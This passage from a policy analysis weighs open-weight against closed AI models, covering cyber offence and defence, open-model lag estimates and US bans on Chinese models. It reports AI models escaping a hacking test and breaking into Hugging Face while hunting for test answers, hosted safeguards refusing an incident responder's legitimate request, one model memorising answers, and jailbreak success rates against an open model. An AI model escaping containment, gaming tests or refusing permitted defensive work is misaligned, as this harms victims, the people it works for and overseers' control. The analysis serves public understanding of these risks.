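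Several Americans made the same case when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The analyst Ben Thompson argued in his newsletter Stratechery that the United States should compete rather than react defensively with more chip bans and regulation. David Sacks, then the White House's new AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. But he presented R1 as a sign of strong competition and a reason to free American developers from regulation, and did not conclude from the distillation claim that Americans should lose access to the model.

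After the July letter, *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the investment firm Foundation Capital, argued for building American models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed models and give other countries the lead in open ones. That warning applies most clearly to rules that also cover American open models. A limit on Chinese models alone might help American developers by removing their cheapest competitors.

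There are now quite a few American open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's models came out in 2025, and Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. The research institute Ai2 makes Olmo, which is open source in the strict sense. In November 2025 The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted roughly 20 American laboratories releasing high-quality models and about as many Chinese ones. But many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences, so they had much less influence.

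The gap between US and Chinese open-weight models has narrowed among smaller models. Inkling 2 Mini, released in late 2026 by the US company Thinking Machines Lab, scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, according to Tom's Hardware. The leading open-weight model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A US startup that wanted a small model to run on its own computers could therefore choose an American one with little loss of quality, but a startup that needed the most capable open-weight model still had to use a Chinese one.

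Chinese models have also become useful to the American developers who are supposed to build their replacements. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, points out that the lab behind Inkling could lawfully learn from Kimi, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' outputs. If the distillation claims are true, some of what American companies discovered reaches other American companies only through China. Sequoia thinks a direct, lawful route is missing. Closed developers could provide one by licensing their outputs to American open-model makers, though they would be helping competitors. Without such a route, a strict ban on Chinese models would make it harder to build the American alternative.

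Supporters of limits can reply that investors won't pay for large American open models while companies can download Chinese ones for free. That is plausible, given Jamison and Yu's estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs. But protection from Chinese competition wouldn't necessarily produce an American equivalent of K3. Customers who lost access to Chinese models might buy closed ones from OpenAI or Anthropic, which have little reason to publish their best weights. Public funding for computing power and training data, which the letter's signatories request, would support open models more directly, without requiring anyone to stop using Kimi.

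## Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

The July letter, which Microsoft and Nvidia published, accepts that nobody can recall released weights but argues that openness still improves security. Attackers already use advanced AI, it says, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. If only a few companies control such models, a failure at one of them affects everyone who relies on it. The letter also cites open-source software as proof that transparency can be safer than secrecy.

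Dario Amodei wrote in his statement for Anthropic that broad access to powerful models seems at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

The letter combines three claims that need separate evidence: that developers repair public source code faster, that open models help defenders find and fix flaws in ordinary software, and that public weights let outsiders find flaws in the model itself. Someone could accept what the letter implies about source code and still oppose publishing the weights of a powerful model.

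### Repairing public source code

When a program's source code is public, anyone can look for mistakes in it and propose a correction. Project Zero, a team at Google, searches widely used software for security flaws and tells the developers about them. In 2022 it reported that the developers of Linux, an open-source operating system, had taken 25 days on average to fix these flaws, compared with 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft.

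The difference is large, but the Linux average comes from only 25 flaws. A Linux fix also has to go through phone and server makers before it reaches their customers. Public code can also go unread. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, encryption software that much of the web used, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

Public code probably gets fixed faster when enough people pay attention to it. That has little bearing on whether models should be open, because a closed model can read public code as well as an open one.

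### Flaws in the model itself

The comparison with software works less well when the flaw is in a model. After OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed, website owners had a strong reason to install the new version, because the flaw endangered their own sites.

Some flaws in a model endanger whoever runs it. If an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in an email, the company running it is at risk, so it will want a corrected model and benefits when outsiders find the problem. But if a model can be talked into helping with a cyberattack, the people who exploit this weakness will keep their old copies.

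Correcting a model is also harder than correcting a program, because the developer can't simply rewrite a faulty line of code. They have to train the model further and then check that its other behaviour hasn't changed. Outside scrutiny of published weights should therefore protect a model's users better than it protects everyone else. Scrutiny can still help developers improve the next model, but that benefit is delayed.

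### From discovery to an installed fix

The letter's remaining claim, that open models help defenders repair ordinary software, depends on which stages of the repair process AI speeds up. A security flaw usually goes through four stages: someone discovers it, someone discloses it, the developer writes a fix, and users install it.

AI helps both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities faster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that frontier agents can now identify previously unknown vulnerabilities on their own. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models did so in July 2026 without seeing the source code. This suggests that keeping code secret offers less protection than it used to. Developers have an advantage because they can search their own code before they release it, but they have to find nearly every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one.

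Disclosure mostly helps attackers move faster. Researchers usually report a flaw to the developer privately and publish the details once a fix exists. The details help customers decide how urgent the fix is, but they also show attackers where to look, and a model can study them in minutes. CrowdStrike (2026) looked at vulnerabilities with a published proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication.

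The 88% exploited within two days is a share of the flaws that attackers exploited, not of all flaws. It also doesn't show how much of the speed came from AI, though CrowdStrike expects frontier models to shorten the time further. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*, the report also suggests that such models are adding to the number of disclosed vulnerabilities. Defenders would then have more flaws to fix in less time.

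Writing the fix is the one stage where AI helps only defenders. Installing the fix is the slowest stage for many organisations, and the one where AI has helped least so far. Staff have to find every affected machine, check that the update doesn't break anything, and arrange a time to restart. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had completely fixed only about 54% of the vulnerabilities it tracked in internet-facing equipment such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

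Suppose a city council takes 32 days to install a fix, and attackers need five days after disclosure to exploit the flaw. The council is exposed for 27 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the council's exposure rises only slightly, to 30 days. But a company that installs fixes in four days was safe before and is now exposed for two days. Faster attacks therefore do the most harm to organisations that used to install fixes in time.

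If the developer discloses the flaw only once the fix is ready, writing the fix faster doesn't shorten the time either organisation is exposed after disclosure, but it does reduce the chance that someone else finds the flaw first. The council would benefit much more from installing fixes faster than from having a better model, open or closed.

### The models that defenders have used

The best-known test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Seven teams built systems to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems together found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and produced fixes for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

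Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but models have improved a great deal since the competition, so the results probably understate what such systems can do now. The competition relied on open code, and the teams later published their own systems. But the teams mostly used closed models, to which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had given them access, so the competition is good evidence for the value of public code but weak evidence for that of public weights.

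The main defensive programmes of 2026 also use closed models. Bloomberg journalists Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets approved security teams use its models' cyber abilities. These programmes are meant to let defenders search their systems for flaws with the strongest models before attackers get anything similar. However, a head start helps little if nobody installs the fixes, and small software companies may not be given access.

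In July the White House added Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of flaws that AI finds. CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI* quotes a senior official as saying that support for the maintainers of open-source AI tools is a big part of Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse could use both open and closed models.

There is less evidence of defenders repairing software with open-weight models. David Sacks, a prominent opponent of restrictions, wrote on X that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His account is anecdotal, and the attack on Hugging Face in the same month is much better documented.

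### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July 2026, the OpenAI models that had escaped from their test began breaking into Hugging Face. Over the following days they moved through several internal systems and obtained some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected a pattern that suggested an intrusion. Staff closed the route the models had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

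They then had to work out what the intruder had done. The record of its actions contained more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys, and would have taken days to read by hand. Willison (2026) highlighted Hugging Face's observation, in its later technical account, that attacks by AI agents leave defenders with far more evidence to interpret.

The security team first sent the records to leading closed models through their developers' commercial services. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the models, but the newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

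The timing may have made this worse. The Stack points out that two weeks earlier, Anthropic had brought back Fable 5 with stricter filters, which it had deliberately set to block some requests that were probably harmless.

The team ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. Within hours, they had used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They did this without sending the stolen credentials or any other evidence outside the company. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the final reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

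Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had been looking for the answers to the hacking test. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

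Opponents of restrictions quickly took up the story. Sacks wrote that guardrails had impaired defensive security and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that a company under attack can't have its tools refusing to examine evidence or its account flagged. His company was more careful in its written account, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines but adding that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

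The Hugging Face case shows that safeguards can block legitimate defenders in an emergency and that an open model below the frontier can help them, but one case can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion, although some accounts implied that the model stopped the attack. The company also had its own chips and expert staff, which a hospital or a school might not have.

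The case also doesn't show that openness favours defenders overall. The attacking models were closed, so closed weights don't prevent every disaster. But the models were running without their usual safeguards, and anyone could have run them that way if OpenAI had published the weights. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the records of the attack, but nobody has shown that it could have carried out or prevented the attack.

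Using GLM-5.2 this way carries its own risk because the records of an attack consist largely of text that the attacker produced, which could include hidden instructions. In the US government's tests, GLM-5.2 was less resistant to such instructions than US closed models. A sensible team would restrict what the model can do while it reads the records.

### Whether vetted access would solve the problem

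After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme. If Hugging Face had belonged to such a programme beforehand, and the filters had allowed members' requests, the refusals would not have been a problem. Hugging Face would also have had a stronger model than GLM-5.2.

Hugging Face would still have had to send an outside company evidence that contained working credentials. If it had used OpenAI's models, it would have sent that evidence to the company whose models were attacking it. A provider can also withdraw access, or a government can order it to, as the US government did with Fable 5 a month earlier. An organisation that has never applied for access would have to prove its identity in the middle of an attack.

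Closed developers could reduce some of these problems by approving applicants within hours and promising not to keep their data. They could also accept many more members, though each one raises the chance that an attacker gets in under a false name or steals an approved user's login.

The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, advises defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. This applies to both open and closed models, and a team can test them in advance. A company like Hugging Face should probably have vetted access to a strong closed model and keep an open model on its own machines as a backup. The backup has to be good at reading records, but not at breaking into systems. The case is therefore a strong argument against banning models like GLM-5.2, but a much weaker one for publishing the weights of the best hacking model.

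### Attackers also chose open models

CrowdStrike signed the July letter, but on 29 October it reported one of the largest known misuses of an open-weight model. It said Vapor Panda, a hacking group with links to China, had used the model to target more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and US defence and semiconductor firms.

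The group used ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The techniques were familiar, and a person chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions.

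The extent of the damage is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations in its report, but told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, as The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) notes. The larger number includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

AI added speed and scale. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a human attacker typically gives up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In one intrusion the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Cheap models lower the cost of such work for attackers, as they lower costs for startups. At list price, that much input would cost $14,000 with Fable 5 and $4,200 with Kimi K3, before any discount for repeated text. It would cost about $320 at $0.23 per million tokens, the average price that Nagle and Yue found for open models in 2025.

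This fits what other investigators have found. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says that state-linked Chinese groups have more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI for routine work. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, calls DeepSeek the "AI of choice" for Chinese hackers because it is fairly powerful and has few safeguards against hacking. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the researchers had seen no incident involving Kimi K3, which they think is too expensive for hackers to run. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) says the FBI reported on 13 November that Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's cheaper Flash family, were the most common on the attackers' ARTEX systems it had examined.

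The attackers may not have needed open weights. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* suggests they might have run DeepSeek on their own machines, but they might instead have paid for a hosted service that didn't stop them. A closed model with equally weak safeguards would then have worked just as well. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. TeamT5 found one group using Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems, and Amazon found attackers stealing other people's access to AI models to pay for further thefts.

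Still, attackers' preference for DeepSeek suggests that safeguards on closed models have some effect. Li said Western models are highly sought after but take much more effort to misuse. Hackers appear to turn to DeepSeek because of the same kind of safeguard that led Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2.

The ARTEX case shows how little a withdrawal achieves. Its developer took the code offline on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies were already in circulation, and Vapor Panda started using it nine days later. Copies of published model weights would likewise be in circulation before any withdrawal.

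Attackers using open models also fail. In July, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had a DeepSeek-based agent choose targets and start attacks by itself. These attempts failed, and the hacker had more success working manually. The campaign did not fully compromise any of its targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. Vapor Panda had more success three months later, but it was already an experienced group before it used AI.

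CyberScoop reports that experts fear unskilled criminals will gain most from widely available tools. Some evidence supports this. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China was probably behind ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions, and the FBI says personal information on about 67,000 people was stolen in those attacks. But the most serious campaigns on record still involved skilled people.

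Counting known cases can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Security companies publish the attacks they discover, but a company that uses an open model to find and fix a flaw rarely makes the news. On present evidence, models like DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 have made known kinds of attack faster and cheaper, and have given defenders a tool that nobody can switch off. Meyers says organisations can still detect these attacks if they monitor their systems around the clock. Many don't, so attackers probably gain more at first. A more capable open model could increase the attackers' advantage if it found new flaws faster than organisations could install fixes.

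### Biology

Biology is a harder case for the letter's signatories, whose argument about defenders deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even if it went well. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines.

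The history of those vaccines supports most of his point. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine eleven months later, and a year after that only about half of the world's population had received a full initial course. AI could have saved almost no time on the design. Clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery took far longer, much as installing a software fix often takes longer than writing it. But a population can't be disconnected while it waits for a vaccine, as an unpatched server can while its owner waits for a fix.

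Attackers also face slow physical steps, because they have to obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work that a language model can explain but not perform. Amodei says only that models may become capable enough to matter, and he wants testing to settle the question. In 2025, OpenAI deliberately made a version of gpt-oss more dangerous, and it did not reach the company's High level in biology. Newer models are more capable, and the concern extends beyond closed developers. According to Ding and Anderson, Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, said in November 2026 that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

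Governments can start protecting people before a vaccine exists. They can stockpile protective equipment, improve ventilation, watch for new outbreaks and require companies that make DNA to check what customers order. Open models might help with some of this work. But these measures take years of investment, so they protect people only if they are in place before an attack.

Cybersecurity and biology also differ in who needs the models. Almost every organisation with a computer network has to defend it, so any list of approved users will leave out most defenders. Far fewer laboratories develop vaccines or study dangerous viruses, and many already work under strict safety rules. A developer could give them vetted access to a model's most sensitive biological knowledge without excluding many defenders. Everyone else could have an open version without that knowledge, if methods of leaving it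 out prove durable in large models.

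## How far open models trail closed ones, and what the delay is worth

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the extra harm this makes possible, beyond what attackers can already do with existing models and tools. Suppose a new open-weight model can find a certain kind of flaw in web servers. Withholding it protects almost nobody if an older open-weight model finds the same flaws. But if the only other model that can find them is closed and refuses such requests, releasing the new one gives attackers a new ability.

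Anthropic used similar reasoning about Fable 5 when it showed that Kimi K2.7 and other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. But an equally capable closed model makes an open release harmless only if attackers can get the closed model to help them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested this for an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, but government testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits.

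Much of the dispute depends on how long it takes the first open-weight model to match a closed model's capabilities. If the lag is years, defenders can adapt before a dangerous ability becomes public, and restricting the release would prevent little. With a lag of only a few months, open models may soon give everyone the abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI reserve for vetted customers. Before Kimi K3, US policymakers took comfort in estimates of six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

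Some security specialists think the lag matters less than this suggests. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe argues that agents criminals can run privately would help them with many tasks at once, and that most criminals aren't held back by any single task. On this view, an open model becomes dangerous when it is good enough for ordinary crime, however far ahead the closed models are. Vapor Panda's use of DeepSeek fits his argument.

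### Estimates since May 2026

To measure the lag, researchers take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and compare the release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), applies this method to the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could know how long open models would take to reach that.

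Three organisations have published the most detailed estimates. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used it to compare overall ability, and Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used a version that covers only cyber skills. The US testing body CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and GLM-5.2 in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute published its results in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

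| Estimate | Open model | Ability tested | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | overall | frontier of about August 2025 | about 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | best since January | overall | average over several models | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | cyber | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
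| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | cyber | frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

CAISI did not convert its GLM-5.2 results into months, so those two figures come from the models' release dates.

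These numbers show no clear trend. Epoch AI had put the overall lag at three months in October 2025, so by its measure the gap grew slightly. The gap shrank by the UK institute's measure, which was six to ten months on cyber tasks for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's later figure is higher than most of the UK institute's, but it comes from different tests.

### Why the estimates differ

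Part of the difference comes from which skills are tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind overall but only five months behind on the UK institute's short cyber tasks. In the institute's simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't a frontier model for hacking even then. A long attack requires a model to stick to a plan for hours, and the institute couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they were bad at hacking or bad at long tasks.

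Public benchmarks also tend to overstate open models' abilities. A developer can tune a model to a well-known test, or the answers can end up in the training data by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, it scored 75.3 in CAISI's evaluation, close to GPT-5.5's 81.0. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on this test.

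The two tests require different skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. But the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across many benchmarks, with public ones understating the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them often use Chinese models through hosting providers, whose technical faults can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results.

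Combining tests into one number creates further uncertainty. CAISI estimates each model's ability from which tasks it solves and how difficult they are. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model 400 points ahead of one that solves half the tasks (odds of 1 to 1) would solve about 91% (odds of 10 to 1). Kimi K3's cyber score came from a single benchmark, so its margin of error was wider than other models'. Neither government body converted the score into a lag in months.

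These figures don't measure how far open models trail the best model that exists, because closed developers have models they haven't released, such as the research prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On the other hand, the UK institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't adjust its setup to maximize their performance.

A reasonable estimate is that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills in mid-2026. For general ability, the private tests suggest that the lag was longer than the four months Epoch AI estimated.

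### Forecasting an open equivalent of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network. The exercise has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one should have finished the exercise between August and November.

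The UK institute warned against extending its estimate in this way, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps and open models might take longer to repeat them. But Kimi K3, an open model, completed the exercise slightly earlier than the extended estimate implied, succeeding once in the ten attempts UK AISI and CAISI gave it in July.

But K3 was unreliable. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, the best of which finished six or seven times out of ten. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to over 40%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are affordable, since the UK institute estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. They would be riskier against a real company, because the simulation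 has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview in August, at least in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic tested both on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. This puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind. K3 had built none in the government's July test, which used the same 41 flaws, so open models improved quickly in this skill.

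GLM-5.3 did worse on attacks with several dependent stages. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Barry's index also places GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

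Some of GLM-5.3's successes may owe more to memory than to skill. In another of Irregular's tests, the model had to find vulnerabilities in open-source code, and code it had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Memorised code helps an attacker exploit flaws that are already public, but would be little use for finding new ones.

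Neither government body appears to have published results on The Last Ones for GLM-5.3 or for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in November. By December the forecast had come true in a narrow sense. Open models had completed one run and roughly equalled Mythos Preview in one skill, but there was no good evidence that any of them could do everything Mythos Preview could do in April.

### What defenders can do in the meantime

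The UK institute describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models. Defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which grew to about 200 organisations, had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after it got access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to the model and partly to better techniques for directing it and filtering out false alarms. Mozilla could have used some of those techniques with weaker models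 too.

A fix protects people only once they install it. Suppose a software company gets early access to a closed model, takes a month to find a flaw and another month to release a fix. A customer that installs the fix within a month is safe three months after the closed model appeared, before an open equivalent arrives. A hospital that needs six months to install it is safe after eight, so it would be exposed for four months if the open model lagged by four months, and for one month if it lagged by seven. A longer lag doesn't help organisations that never install the fix, and Verizon's data suggest there are many of them. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, similarly argues that hospitals can't change as fast as ransomware gangs.

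The lag also helps less with flaws that defenders find after a capable open model is available, because attackers can use each fix to find the flaw. Turning a fix into an attack used to take a long time. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix, according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for eight of the flaws.

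By October an open model could do similar work. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can read a fix before users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla could reduce this risk by shipping fixes sooner after publishing the code, but a head start in finding flaws wouldn't remove it.

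Attackers without much money may have to wait longer than the lag between open and closed models, since few can run a model as large as K3 privately. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models within a year. This extra delay is uncertain, though. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

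A delay of a few months would help less against biological attacks, because vaccines take much longer than that to test, make and deliver. The cyber estimates also don't show how far open models trail in biology.

### Whether chip and distillation limits lengthen the lag

In November, Tom's Hardware suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. It started from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and assumed that limits on chips and distillation would slow Chinese developers further. The article gives no method for reaching nine months, so the figure is best treated as a guess.

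The article's other evidence is suggestive. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. That 18-point gap is twice the one between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June, but Artificial Analysis had since changed its tests in ways that slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing. The article also presents Barry's figure of six to seven months as a general gap in intelligence, although it covers only cyber skills. American developers had also released better models, which would have widened the gap even without new limits on China.

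The evidence that chip limits can delay releases is more direct. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Reuters reported that Z.ai postponed models as a result. Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region now had spare capacity, which suggests that Chinese customers did lose access. The effect may fade if Huawei's chips improve, and chip limits don't weaken models that are already public.

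The effect of limits on distillation is harder to judge. According to The Information, DeepSeek is struggling with the new defences. But a Chinese developer can train a model for hacking directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Chinese laboratories were fine-tuning open-weight models for cyber tasks. Such training would still need chips, so chip limits probably offer a better chance of a longer delay.

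If the limits did raise the lag to nine months, the hospital in the example would have installed its fix with a month to spare. That benefit would also require that no developer elsewhere, including in the United States, publish an equally capable model sooner.

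## US proposals to limit Chinese models, and whether they could work

Chip limits may slow the development of the next Chinese model, but they don't affect copies of Kimi K3 that American companies already have. Other US proposals would restrict the use of Chinese models directly. By early December 2026, only restrictions on government use had taken effect, and private companies could still run any Chinese model.

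### Bans on government use

The first bans covered DeepSeek. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking it on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices, and Texas and Virginia introduced similar bans. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) also lists restrictions on government staff in New York and Tennessee.

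Congress then banned DeepSeek at the Pentagon through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law on military policy. The ban also names High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026).

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the broadest order so far, using a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Under this law, a council of several agencies investigates suppliers and recommends which to exclude. The homeland security secretary then decides for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for military systems and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The supplier has 30 days to respond to a recommendation and can appeal to a federal court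 within 60 days of an order.

Mullin issued the order on 24 July 2026, but the government did not publish it until 20 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". According to the law firm Wiley in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), many contractors must also make reasonable efforts to find out whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in government work, and report any use within three business days of finding it.

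The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence issued parallel orders, which Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes as narrower. None of these orders stops private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek in their own work (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

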